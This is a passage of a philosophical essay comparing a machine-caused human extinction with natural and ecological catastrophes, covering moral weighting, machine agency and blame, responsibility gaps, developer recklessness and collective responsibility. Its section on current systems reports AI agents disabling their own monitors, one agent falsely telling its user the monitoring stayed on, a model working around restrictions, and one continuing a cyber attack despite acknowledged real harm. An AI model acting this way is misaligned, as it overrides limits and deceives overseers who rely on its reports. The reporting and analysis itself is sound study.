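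Policy research on terrorism doesn't support a w of about 2, because the extra value it puts on preventing deaths doesn't measure the badness of being wronged. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) reports that the best estimates used for US regulation value small reductions in risk at an average of about $6.5 million per life saved, and suggests that the right figure for terrorism might be twice that. The reasons it gives are that people may dread terrorism more than risks at work and see it as more ambiguous, less voluntary and less controllable. A volcano that threatened everyone would also be terrifying and beyond anyone's control, but it wouldn't wrong anyone.

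The weight w also depends on whom the wrong is bad for. If it is bad for each victim, the extra badness grows with the number of deaths, and w stays the same. If it is bad mainly for the killer, the extra badness may hardly grow. Suppose becoming a mass murderer is as bad as 1,000 deaths, and a single machine kills everyone. Then w is 1 + 1,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1.000000125.

On the further-loss view, even a large w may make almost no difference. Let D be the number of deaths and F the number of future lives lost. If only the deaths carry the extra weight, the extermination is worse than the natural disaster by this ratio:

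(w × D + F) ÷ (D + F)

With Sagan's 500 trillion future lives and a w of 2, the ratio is about 1.000016. The first project would win only if w were more than 31,000. Someone could avoid this by also giving extra weight to the lost future, but they would then have to explain whom the machines wrong by preventing future lives.

Giving wrongs absolute priority would mean that no number of accidental deaths could outweigh one murder. The pilot would have to rescue one person from the saboteur and leave a thousand on the rocks. A government would have to choose a project that cut the chance of extermination by one in a billion over one that cut the chance of an equally deadly eruption from 50 per cent to zero. An absolute ban on killing doesn't require any of this, because it only forbids killing, and a government that prepares for volcanoes doesn't kill anyone by doing so.

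### Killers that can't do wrong

If the machines are not moral agents, they can't wrong anyone, and their victims are more like people mauled by a bear. The extra weight then seems to disappear. Someone who is unsure whether the machines are moral agents can use the expected weight, 1 + q × (w − 1), where q is the chance that they are. If w is 2, the first project wins only if q is more than 50 per cent.

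The people who built the machines may still have acted wrongly, for example by ignoring warnings. Their victims would then have died through human recklessness, much like those in case 4, so it would be unfair to add weight to the extermination but not to the collapse. The comparison depends on the ratio of the two weights. If a death from deliberate killing counts as 1.5 and a death from recklessness as 1.2, the extermination is only 1.25 times as bad as a collapse with the same number of deaths.

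### Nobody left to respond

After an ordinary murder, people can punish the killer, and the killer can apologize to the family. *Reparative Justice* (2018) puts less emphasis on punishment than on how wrongdoers should repair the damage, meet the victims' needs and prevent similar harms. After human extinction, surviving machines might regret what they had done, but no victims or relatives would remain for them to apologize to or compensate.

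Someone could argue that the extermination is worse than the volcano because a terrible wrong would go unanswered forever. But the absence of survivors also removes some of the usual reasons for taking wrongs more seriously than accidents. We pursue murderers partly to protect their next victims and to reassure everyone else, and after an extinction there is nobody to protect or reassure. Nobody would mourn or remember the dead in either ending, so that loss doesn't make the extermination worse. If the machines stopped after killing 90 per cent of humanity, the survivors would have to live knowing that something had tried to destroy them and might try again. In that respect, the difference between an attack and an accident could matter more if a catastrophe left survivors than if it killed everyone.

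## Deciding whether a machine can intend harm, and who answers for it

So far we have treated the machines in cases 1 and 2 as moral agents. If they are not, then nobody committed murder in case 1, and the blame falls on the people behind the machines or on no one. A machine might act on purpose without deserving blame, like a bear that raids a tent, so we have to ask separately whether machines can intend harm and whether they can be blamed for it.

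Case 1 is murder, in the moral sense, if the machines intend the deaths and we can fairly blame them. If they intend the deaths but we can't fairly blame them, it is more like an animal attack. If they intend nothing, it is a machine failure, like a lift falling when its cable snaps.

### What it takes to intend something

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well and often by assuming that it does, and that we can mostly ignore what goes on inside it. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. We take it towards a chess opponent when we assume that she wants to win and knows the rules, and so expect her to protect her queen.

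This approach can even be used to tell cases 1 and 2 apart. If a few thousand people started growing mushrooms in disused mines, anyone who assumed that the machines want humans gone would expect an attack on the mines, while anyone who assumed that the machines only want farmland would not.

Critics object that this makes agency a matter of interpretation, since we can also predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) keeps Dennett's method but treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Successful prediction alone is not enough for List. A description of the thermostat's switch explains its behaviour just as well and more simply, so we have no reason to call it an agent, and List thinks the same of a chess computer. We have better reason when something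 is so complex that we can't practically explain it without mentioning goals and beliefs.

List adds a test: an aim controls an action if the system would not have acted without the aim, and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. The machines in case 1 pass if they would have spared the harvests without the aim of getting rid of people, and would have attacked rice as readily as wheat. On this view, an aim can control what a computer does even though the computer only follows its code, just as we explain a voter's choice by her beliefs and preferences even though her neurons only follow the laws of physics.

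Other philosophers want to examine how a machine produces its behavior, because one that looked up every response in an enormous table might be as predictable as a chess player without having any plans. Michael Bratman's theory of planning suggests three signs of intention: the agent works out how to achieve its aim, rules out options that would get in the way, and keeps adjusting course until it succeeds. A machine that intended our deaths would work out how to reach the people it had missed and would reject an easier plan that let some of them live, while a machine that only foresaw our deaths would do neither.

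Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting text. Levinstein and Herrmann point out, in a paper that List discusses, that an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Training could therefore produce internal states that function as beliefs. List also describes a study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models had learned representations of places and dates that stayed stable when the wording of a question changed. Language agents are programs that combine a language model with a memory and goals, and some of them store their observations and goals in ordinary text files. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes the stronger claim that such agents have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories, though perhaps not according to a theory that requires inner workings like a human's.

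*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical and finds no strong evidence that AI systems have real intentionality or agency. It argues that a model's words could refer to things in the world without the model intending anything, just as a dot on a map refers to a town. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a language model's goals are much harder to guess than a dog's. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants to eat, flee, fight or mate. If a model that only produces text contradicts itself, we have no other behaviour to judge it by and no obvious way to tell which statement it believes.

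The machines in case 1 would leave far more evidence, because they act. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) treats an AI system as having agency to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals. By that standard, machines that ruined the wheat, then the rice and then the mushrooms would have a good deal of agency.

A third view is that a machine can intend harm only if it is conscious. John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers make sense to people outside, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle thought that a computer running a program is in the same position. He also thought that a mental state has to be at least potentially conscious to count as a real intention. A sleeping woman can still intend to visit her mother on Sunday, because she could wake up and think about it.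 On Searle's view, saying that a machine that feels nothing wants to kill people is only a figure of speech, like saying that water wants to run downhill.

List treats consciousness and free will as separate. We can describe choosing and controlling an action from the outside, while consciousness is what something is like from the inside, so it makes sense to imagine a being that chooses without experiencing anything. Anyone defending the mines would be wise to act as if List were right, since the attacks would follow the same plan either way.

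### What it takes to deserve blame

On List's account, free will alone doesn't make a machine responsible for what it does. Great apes probably have free will on his account, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, attributes a similar view to Dennett, for whom moral agents are only a subset of intentional systems. An AI might have roughly the standing of an infant or a complex animal.

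John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two of the philosophers behind the example of Mary and the library bomb, offer one theory of what else blame requires. They hold people responsible for acts that come from a way of deciding that responds to reasons. Someone deciding that way would recognize a sensible range of reasons, including moral ones, and in at least one possible situation a good enough reason would change what they do. A language model can already explain at length why killing is wrong, but on this theory it could be blamed for killing only if such reasons could also stop it.

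Fischer and Ravizza add that an agent's way of deciding must be its own. Machines might fail this condition if their developers had trained them to want to kill. But parents and schools also shape how children decide, and we still blame those children for what they do as adults.

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from how people react to one another. If someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Strawson treats blame as one of a family of such reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us. We suspend these reactions towards small children and people with severe mental illness, and think instead about how to manage, treat or train them.

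Strawson's account covers case 2 as well as case 1, since people resent indifference too. Starving people would surely resent the machines, but people also get angry at printers, so resentment alone doesn't show that its target is responsible. Whether the resentment is justified depends on whether a machine could take part in a moral relationship, for example by keeping a promise to its own disadvantage or admitting that it had wronged someone. Strawson's readers could disagree about whether a machine that felt nothing could do that or only imitate it.

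A stricter view is that only a being that can suffer deserves blame. Robert Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that we can't hold a machine responsible unless we can punish it, and that we can't punish something that can't suffer. Carissa Véliz reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that nobody can understand what it means to cause pain without having felt any, so an algorithm that feels nothing lacks the understanding that moral responsibility requires.

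Companies are a difficult case for this view. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* points out that we resent and denounce corporations and states for wrongdoing, and may demand fines or reparations from them, though a corporation has no feelings of its own. Sparrow could reply that a company's directors can at least feel ashamed, while no one in a server can feel anything.

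We can combine these theories by assuming that the machines in case 1 are skilled planners with a stable internal aim of getting rid of people. We also assume that they can follow a moral argument and occasionally act on one, but feel nothing.

| | Blame requires responding to moral reasons | Blame requires a place in moral relationships | Blame requires suffering or guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intention is whatever predicts behaviour well** | Murder | Murder if such relationships don't need feelings; otherwise an animal attack | Animal attack |
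| **Intention needs internal states that work as beliefs and plans** | Murder | Murder if such relationships don't need feelings; otherwise an animal attack | Animal attack |
| **Intention needs consciousness** | Machine failure | Machine failure | Machine failure |

If the machines only behaved as though they had a stable aim, the verdicts in the middle row would change to machine failure. If they had no grasp of moral reasons, every verdict of murder would change to animal attack. If they could feel pain and guilt, all nine verdicts would be murder.

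A reader who is unsure which theory is right can still estimate q, the chance that the machines are moral agents. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they can intend and a 55 per cent chance that they meet the conditions for blame, and the two are independent, q is 38.5 per cent. If a wrongful death counts double, that is too low for the project against extermination to beat the one against a natural disaster, which requires 50 per cent. But both doubts may come from one doubt about whether machines are conscious, in which case q could be as high as 55 per cent, just enough to meet the requirement.

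### What current systems show

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which AI agents weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents were doing coding jobs. Each considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pushed too hard to finish the job, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

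Those two explanations resemble cases 2 and 1, respectively. An agent that loses its monitor while trying to finish a job is like the machines that take the farmland for computers, because the job would have gone just as well with the monitor running. An agent that wants to avoid monitoring targets the monitor itself. The agent may also have misread an instruction, which would be closer to a machine failure.

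Language models make false statements about their own work even when they have nothing to gain, so the false denial is weaker evidence that the agent was knowingly hiding wrongdoing than it probably would be from a human employee. List's test would help more. Researchers could give an agent a job it can finish without touching the monitor and see whether it weakens the monitor anyway. OpenAI is developing evaluations of whether its models are inclined to evade monitoring, which could provide this kind of evidence.

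Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also from October, describes cases in which the company's model, Claude, took actions nobody had intended on real websites and computer systems. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

An earlier Anthropic assessment, from September 2026, bears more directly on what a model foresees. It examined incidents in which models had caused trouble during cybersecurity exercises. When Anthropic changed the record of one incident to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, the model continued the attack, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A person who did that would be reckless, but the models never strayed from the exercises they had been given, and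 in some cases they tried to stop.

These incidents show how hard it is to establish a machine's aim, even when its developer has the records, the model and time to run further tests. None of them shows a machine that wants people dead. Investigators of case 1 would have at most five years, after which no one would be left to receive their findings.

### The responsibility gap

If case 1 is an animal attack or a machine failure, we would expect to blame the owner or the manufacturer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how this works for simple machines. We hold a driver responsible for where a car goes when the car works as designed, and we may hold the manufacturer responsible when it departs from its specification.

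Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn don't fit this pattern. The operator can't fully control such a machine, and the manufacturer can't predict what it will do after it has learned from experience. It would be unfair to blame either of them for something nobody had enough control over. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap.

Sparrow applied the idea to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The programmers might have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, the officer who sent it out did not choose these, and the aircraft can't suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death.

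Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who doubt that the responsibility gap exists, those who think it exists but needn't concern us much, and those who think it exists and should concern us.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies. We can ask for an explanation, criticize a flaw or impose a correction, and a machine might be a suitable target for some of these responses, if not all. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI creates a responsibility gap. Someone could go further and say that there is too much responsibility, since developers, investors, customers and regulators may all have contributed.

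List compares AI systems with organized groups. Philip Pettit has used the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed 193 people, to argue that we may need to blame a company for more than the sum of what its members did wrong. The official inquiry had found sloppiness throughout the company. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argues that holding the group itself responsible can prevent some responsibility gaps. *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* sets out the conditions that List and Pettit propose. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and control what it does, and an AI company meets these conditions about as well as a ferry company does.

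In *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), List tentatively argues that an AI system could itself also qualify as responsible. Until one does, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers had designed them to act morally or if someone had agreed in advance to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that the demand for moral AI is too strict, because there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that an agreement can transfer responsibility to a group only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible. If humanity went extinct, an agreement to pay damages would be worthless because nobody could collect them.

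Another reply appeals to vicarious responsibility, which is responsibility for what another agent does. Parents apologize for a window their child broke, even if they raised the child well. Trystan Goetze argues that people who build autonomous systems are similarly tied to what those systems do, and should take responsibility for it even if they are not to blame. Bernard Williams had described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of the driver if he felt no worse about it than a bystander did. But nobody is left after an extinction to make or receive amends, so this kind of responsibility matters only if it makes builders more careful beforehand.

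John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* he argues that people sometimes face choices in which every option is terrible, and that handing such a choice to a machine could spare them the burden. One example might be deciding which of two dying patients gets a hospital's only ventilator. Building a machine that could kill everyone is different, because the developer can choose not to build it.

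The gap is also narrower in case 1 than in Matthias's examples. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) attributes responsibility gaps to users' and developers' incomplete control over AI agents. But a person can be to blame for giving up control. A man who lets a tiger loose in a playground is to blame for the attack even though he couldn't predict which child it would target. Similarly, a developer who expects that a system might kill everyone can be to blame without knowing that it will start with the wheat.

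### Developers who know the risk

People act negligently when they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed, and recklessly when they notice a serious risk and take it without a good enough reason. A roofer who throws old tiles into the street without looking is negligent, but he is reckless if he sees a crowd below and throws the tiles anyway.

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have since built much more powerful systems. If one of those systems killed everyone, the people in charge could hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk. They might say they had thought that system was safe, but unless they had good grounds for thinking so, the charge would be negligence.

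A developer who talks openly about the danger can't later claim not to have known about it. That developer therefore looks reckless, while one who never mentions the danger looks only careless. This may seem unfair, but deliberate ignorance is not much of an excuse either, for a developer or for the people in case 5. The candid developer can still argue that the risk was justified, because taking a known risk is not reckless if there is a good enough reason for it, as when a surgeon performs a dangerous operation that the patient needs.

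**Rivals would go ahead anyway.** Williams's example of George fits this defence well. George, a chemist with a family to feed, is offered a job developing chemical weapons. He hates the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will do it faster. Williams didn't think George should obviously take the job, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

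Even if only results matter, the defence depends on figures that nobody knows. Suppose that if a careful company stays out, its rivals will build a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the company joins in, it has a 40 per cent chance of building its own system first, with a 5 per cent risk, but the added competition makes the rivals hurry and raises their risk to 12 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 12 = 9.2 per cent, slightly below the original 10. If the competition pushes the rivals' risk above about 13.3 per cent, joining increases the overall risk.

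Every company can also describe itself as the careful one. If five companies each continue only because the other four will, all five have a reason to want an agreement that stops everybody. A developer that sincerely relies on this defence should therefore support such an agreement and accept inspections. A developer that opposes any limit on its own work has a much weaker claim that its rivals leave it no choice.

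**The expected benefits are worth it.** Advanced AI might cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, and those people would have a complaint against anyone who held it back. But the alternative is often to build the same thing later and more carefully. Suppose a ten-year delay led to 100 million deaths. By the calculation used for case 4, the delay would still be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. If Sagan's future people count too, a cut of more than about one in five million would be enough. An equivalence theorist could therefore approve of a gamble that a further-loss theorist would find monstrous.

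**We are working on safety.** In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways that its existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access. It said the experience supported its policy of releasing systems in stages and learning from each one.

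This is clearly better than carrying on without a pause and should reduce the blame for any later harm, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Learning from failures also requires that someone survive them. A method that finds nine faults out of ten may be excellent for a word processor, but it would not be good enough if the tenth fault killed everyone.

These defences don't apply equally to everyone in a company. A chief executive who could halt a project carries more of the blame than a junior engineer who could only resign. A safety researcher may have joined to lower the risk, although she may also help the company look responsible enough to continue.

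### Imposing the risk without asking

Nearly everything we do puts strangers at some risk. Planes can crash into the houses they fly over, and airlines don't ask the residents for permission. If we needed everyone's consent, a single objector could ground every flight. Delay also imposes risks without consent, since a patient who might have been cured hasn't agreed to wait. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it could answer that withholding a cure is different from endangering a healthy person, but the patient still has a complaint.

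Sven Ove Hansson suggests a weaker condition than consent. We may expose a person to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A cyclist puts up with the danger from cars partly because ambulances use the same roads to reach her. AI could satisfy this condition if its benefits reached everybody. It would not satisfy the condition for a farmer who shares the risk of extinction with an AI company's shareholders but gets little or nothing in return.

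Even a widely shared benefit may not be worth the risk for every person. In a rich country, a ten-year-old has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in the next year, and an eighty-year-old about 1 in 20. The eighty-year-old might reasonably accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction to get medicines this year rather than in twenty years. The child could wait for them and has far more years to lose.

Robert Nozick thought that people may sometimes impose risks if they compensate those they endanger. After an extinction there would be nobody to pay, so the developer would have to pay beforehand. Robinson and colleagues report a figure of $6.5 million per life for US regulation, which makes a 1 per cent chance of death worth $65,000. Paying that to 8 billion people would cost $520 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. The $6.5 million figure comes from small risks to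 Americans, and people in poorer countries might accept less, but even a tenth of the total would be far more than any company could pay.

The remaining possibility is a collective decision. Governments impose some risks on people who voted against them, and we usually accept this if the vote was fair and the risk was moderate. A company's board has no such authority, and warning the public about a danger is not asking permission to create it. Approval by one government would leave most of the problem unsolved, because people in every other country would face the same risk without a vote.

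## Sharing out responsibility for a collapse that nobody intended

An AI company that endangers everyone can be identified, and so can its directors. But nobody could list all the people who wear out the world's soil and water, and most of them are only trying to make a living. *The Moral and Political Challenges of Climate Change* (2006), by the philosopher Dale Jamieson, explains why this kind of harm hardly strikes people as wrong. Jamieson starts with an ordinary bicycle theft and changes the case until it resembles climate change.

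| Version | What it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. Jack deliberately steals Jill's bicycle. | Nothing |
| 2. Jack and some strangers, acting independently, each take one part of it. | A single culprit |
| 3. Jack takes one part from each of many bicycles, including Jill's. | A single victim with a serious loss |
| 4. Jack orders a used bicycle from a shop, which leads to Jill losing hers on another continent. | Intention, and closeness in space |
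| 5. Jack uses up materials that people will need for making bicycles centuries later, so Jill can never have one. | Closeness in time, and a victim he could identify |
| 6. Jack and many strangers, acting independently, set off events that prevent many future people in another part of the world from ever having bicycles. | All of these |

Jamieson calls the plain theft a paradigm moral problem, because one person intentionally harms another and we can easily tell who did what to whom. Climate change has much the same structure as the last version. He thinks this helps explain why many people don't treat it as an urgent moral problem, but it doesn't excuse anyone, since some people still act in ways that harm others.

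Some of these changes matter more than others. The strangers who take Jill's bicycle apart have plainly robbed her, though none of them took all of it. The wrong shrinks much more when Jack merely orders a used bicycle, because he no longer means to take anything from anyone. If we restore the intention in the last version, so that Jack and the strangers set out to deprive future people of bicycles, their distance from those people hardly seems to excuse them. Jamieson leaves open whether Jack knows what his actions will lead to, which is the difference between cases 4 and 5.

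Jamieson's *Climate Change, Responsibility, and Justice* (2010) went further, arguing that we will have to revise some central moral concepts before we can see climate change as clearly involving moral wrongs. Kingston's *Climate Change as a three part ethical problem* contrasts this with Stephen Gardiner's view that the responsibility is already clear and institutions are failing to meet it. A reader who had no trouble blaming the people in case 4 has some reason to side with Gardiner.

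### Whether one person's contribution does any harm

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines driving a gas-guzzling car on a sunny Sunday just for fun. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, and nobody could trace a storm or a drought to it. He surveys a range of moral principles and finds none that obliges individuals to cut their emissions, though he thinks governments should act. *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2018) defends the same conclusion for people who emit reasonable amounts purely for enjoyment.

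*Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) replies that a large quantity of gas is only many small quantities added together. If the large quantity does harm and a small enough one would not, then some addition takes the total past the point where harm begins, so at least one small addition does harm.

Parfit had already considered tiny contributions to harm in *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, and each victim is wired to a machine. One turn of a machine's switch makes no difference that the victim can feel, but a thousand turns cause agony. At first, each torturer turns one victim's switch a thousand times. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer exactly as before, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers were still acting very wrongly. Perhaps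 an effect can be a harm even if nobody notices it, or an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Unlike the torturers, who intend the pain, the people in case 4 don't intend a famine. This matters to Christopher Kutz, who holds people accountable for a collective wrong if they intentionally take part in a shared enterprise. Farmers who have never met share no enterprise, so anyone who wants to blame them needs another reason, such as their knowledge that the damage adds up.

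Kagan doubts that any of the torturers is harmless. If we asked a victim after every turn whether the pain was worse than at the start, the answer would be no after the first turn and yes after the thousandth, so it must change somewhere in between. Any torturer might be the one who changes it. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan compares this to buying a chicken from a butcher who orders 25 more each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect, but one in 25 leads to an order for 25 birds, an average of one bird per purchase. Julia Nefsky objects that a harm may have no exact turning point, just as no single grain turns a scattering of sand into a heap.

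Cullity (2019) argues in *Climate harms* that harm from climate change can't rise perfectly smoothly with emissions, because nobody suffers a two-billionth of a death. The harm may come in steps, so that most emissions do nothing and a few bring on an extra storm or epidemic. Or the weather may be so chaotic that a single drive could either cause a storm or prevent one. Nobody knows which is right, but Cullity thinks it makes no moral difference, because more emissions mean more harm on average either way. He compares emitting to dumping toxic waste near a town, which can be reckless even if the waste never reaches the water supply.

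### An average American's share

In 2011, John Nolt estimated how much of the harm from climate change an average American causes. As Eriksson explains in *Calculating individual contributions to climate change*, Nolt divided the emissions of the United States by its population and calculated that an average American's lifetime share of the total harm was about one two-billionth. He also estimated that climate change would kill or seriously harm two billion people over the next thousand years, or perhaps more. Multiplying the two figures gives one person, and Nolt concluded that an average American causes the death or serious suffering of one or two people.

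Both figures are very rough. Eriksson points out that an average hides the difference between Americans who emit a lot and those who emit little, and that nobody can measure harm that mostly lies in the future. Cullity objects that Nolt assumed without argument that 4 per cent of the world's population would suffer serious harm or death.

Cullity bases his own estimate on studies that put climate deaths at 150,000 in 2000 and 300,000 in 2010. He extends this trend to 1.8 degrees of warming, which gives 540,000 deaths a year, and assumes this rate continues for a thousand years, for a total of 540 million. One two-billionth of that total is about a quarter of a death, and the same method gives about 290 cases of serious but non-fatal harm. He thinks the true figures are probably higher.

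In *How much harm does each of us do?*, Broome (2021) tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world does very little about climate change, and by about half a year if its response is moderately strong. The harm one person does therefore depends partly on what everyone else does.

In *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, Kawall (2011) objects to the multiplication itself, using the example of a choice between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and dividing that dose among two billion people. By Nolt's arithmetic, both options amount to one death, since one two-billionth of two billion deaths is one death, but dividing the poison would probably hurt nobody.

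As Kawall recognizes, emitters, unlike this poisoner, do not act alone. If two billion poisoners each divided a lethal dose among the same two billion victims, every victim would swallow a full dose and die. This would be like the case of Parfit's torturers on a larger scale, and dividing the deaths equally among the poisoners would give one each, as Nolt's method does.

Avram Hiller defends this kind of averaging in *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*. He treats the average as an estimate of the harm to expect from an additional emission, not as one person's share of the total. Using Nolt's figures, he calculates that a 25-mile Sunday drive does about six hours of serious harm, which he compares to leaving somebody stranded for an afternoon.

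### Eight deaths each

Suppose that a billion people overuse the soil by the same amount and 8 billion people die when the harvests fail. Dividing the deaths equally makes each farmer responsible for eight. Another method is to count the deaths each farmer could have prevented by stopping alone, which depends on how many farmers it took to make the harvests fail. If 700 million were enough, each farmer is responsible for no deaths, although just over 300 million of them could have saved everyone by stopping together. If it took all one billion, each farmer could have saved everyone and is therefore responsible for all 8 billion deaths.

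The farmers probably don't know where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from one person to a billion, each farmer has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference, which comes to eight expected deaths. If it could be anywhere up to 2 billion, there is only a 50 per cent chance of collapse and the figure falls to four. Once everyone knows that the total has passed the threshold by a wide margin, the figure falls to zero. On this calculation, no farmer then has a reason to stop, because the harvests will fail whatever any one of them does.

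Hiller answers a similar worry by arguing that delaying a catastrophe is worth something even if we can't prevent it. The argument still applies to extinction, because the date can change even though the number of deaths can't get any higher. If a billion people could postpone the end by ten years by using less, each person's equal share of the benefit would be 80 years of life.

Equal shares are also unrealistic. If the heaviest 100 million users did half the damage, they would account for 40 deaths each, and each of the other users for about four and a half. But we can't work out how much someone is to blame from their share of the deaths. When ten men beat a stranger to death, we don't hold each of them responsible for a tenth of a murder. Each person's blame doesn't have to shrink as the group grows, although people in a very large group may have better excuses.

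### Governments and companies

In cases 4 and 5, farmers pump from a shrinking aquifer (an underground store of water), a ministry licenses their wells, a grain company buys the crop and shoppers buy the bread. In case 4 they all know that the water may run out, while in case 5 none of them does.

In case 4, the ministry and the company easily meet List and Pettit's conditions for holding a group responsible, because they know the danger and can do something about it. The ministry could refuse licences, and the company could pay more for crops that need less water. The ministry controls 100,000 wells, so it can't say that its contribution makes no difference. In case 5, the ministry couldn't have judged the danger, but if it never measured the aquifer, it may be to blame for that, since measuring aquifers is part of its job.

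The world's farmers and shoppers can't make decisions together, so List and Pettit's conditions don't apply to them as a group. Placani, in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, draws on Elizabeth Cripps's idea that an unorganized group can be weakly collectively responsible, which roughly means that its members could have foreseen that their separate, avoidable acts would add up to serious harm. Many of the farmers and shoppers in case 4 meet this condition, but those in case 5 don't if nobody could have foreseen the danger. Cripps thinks the resulting duties are mainly collective, while Placani argues that they also require each person to cut their own emissions.

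### Taking part in an unjust system

Iris Marion Young thought blame was often the wrong response to harm that many people produce by following ordinary rules. One of her examples was the clothing trade. Shoppers don't mistreat garment workers, but their purchases help sustain the factories that do. Young held that everyone who takes part in such a system shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. People can have this responsibility without being guilty of anything, and those with more power or more to gain from the system have to do more.

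In case 4, the farmer and the shopper should therefore campaign for limits on pumping, even if we can't fairly blame either for growing or eating wheat. Aufrecht (2011), in *Climate Change and Structural Emissions*, similarly argues that individuals should concentrate on changing systems such as laws and the design of cities. Kawall also puts political action ahead of extreme personal sacrifice. He says most Americans would find it very hard to live with almost no emissions, partly because nearly every job depends on fossil fuels.

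Young's approach barely applies to case 5 until the harvests begin to fail, because nobody knows before then that the system needs changing. Martha Nussbaum raised a more general objection. If people have a responsibility to change a system and do nothing for twenty years, it seems odd never to blame them for those years. Extinction makes this objection harder to avoid, because people have no later chance to do better.

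### Knowledge and power

Another approach gives the most responsibility to those who know the most and can do the most, whatever they contributed to the damage. In case 4, this means the minister, the grain company's directors and the scientists who study the aquifer. A scientist who takes no water from the aquifer still has a duty to warn people. A farmer with one field may know that the water in his well is falling, but he can do very little about it alone. In case 5 nobody has the knowledge, so the responsibility falls on those who had the means to find out.

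This approach is better for working out who should act than who is to blame. If someone pushes a child into a river and only one passer-by can swim, the swimmer has the strongest duty to rescue the child, but the person who pushed her is to blame for the danger. People can also have less power than they seem to. A minister who closes the wells may lose the next election to someone who promises to reopen them.

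We can use more than one approach. In case 4, List and Pettit's conditions give the strongest grounds for blame, because the ministry and the company had real control. Young's account is more useful to shoppers who want to know what they should do now. Knowledge and power matter most when someone has to act first.

### From misfortune to recklessness

New knowledge can turn case 5 into case 4, even if the soil and water stay the same. Suppose a survey shows that the aquifer will be empty in thirty years. The earlier pumping was a misfortune, unless somebody should have checked sooner. If the ministry reads the survey and keeps issuing licences without a good enough reason, it is reckless, and each further year of pumping is harder to excuse.

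The knowledge may not reach everyone. If the ministry hides the survey, the same collapse is case 4 for the ministry and case 5 for the farmers. If the grain company then pays for articles claiming that the aquifer is refilling, it is also partly to blame for the farmers' ignorance. Jamieson cites a 2009 poll in which 44 per cent of American voters thought that long-term planetary trends were the main cause of climate change. He found it hard to argue that these voters were to blame for their ignorance when prominent public figures denied the problem and science education was so poor.

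Ministers who have read the UK government's 2026 assessment have been warned, so they can no longer claim to be in case 5. They can still argue about how much to spend on prevention, because the assessment's confidence in the timing is low.

Not everyone who knowingly contributes to a collapse is reckless. Henry Shue distinguishes emissions that people need to survive from emissions for luxuries, and we can divide water use the same way. Someone who pumps water to grow this year's food may have no reasonable alternative, unlike someone who pumps it to fill a swimming pool.

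### How machines could do this too

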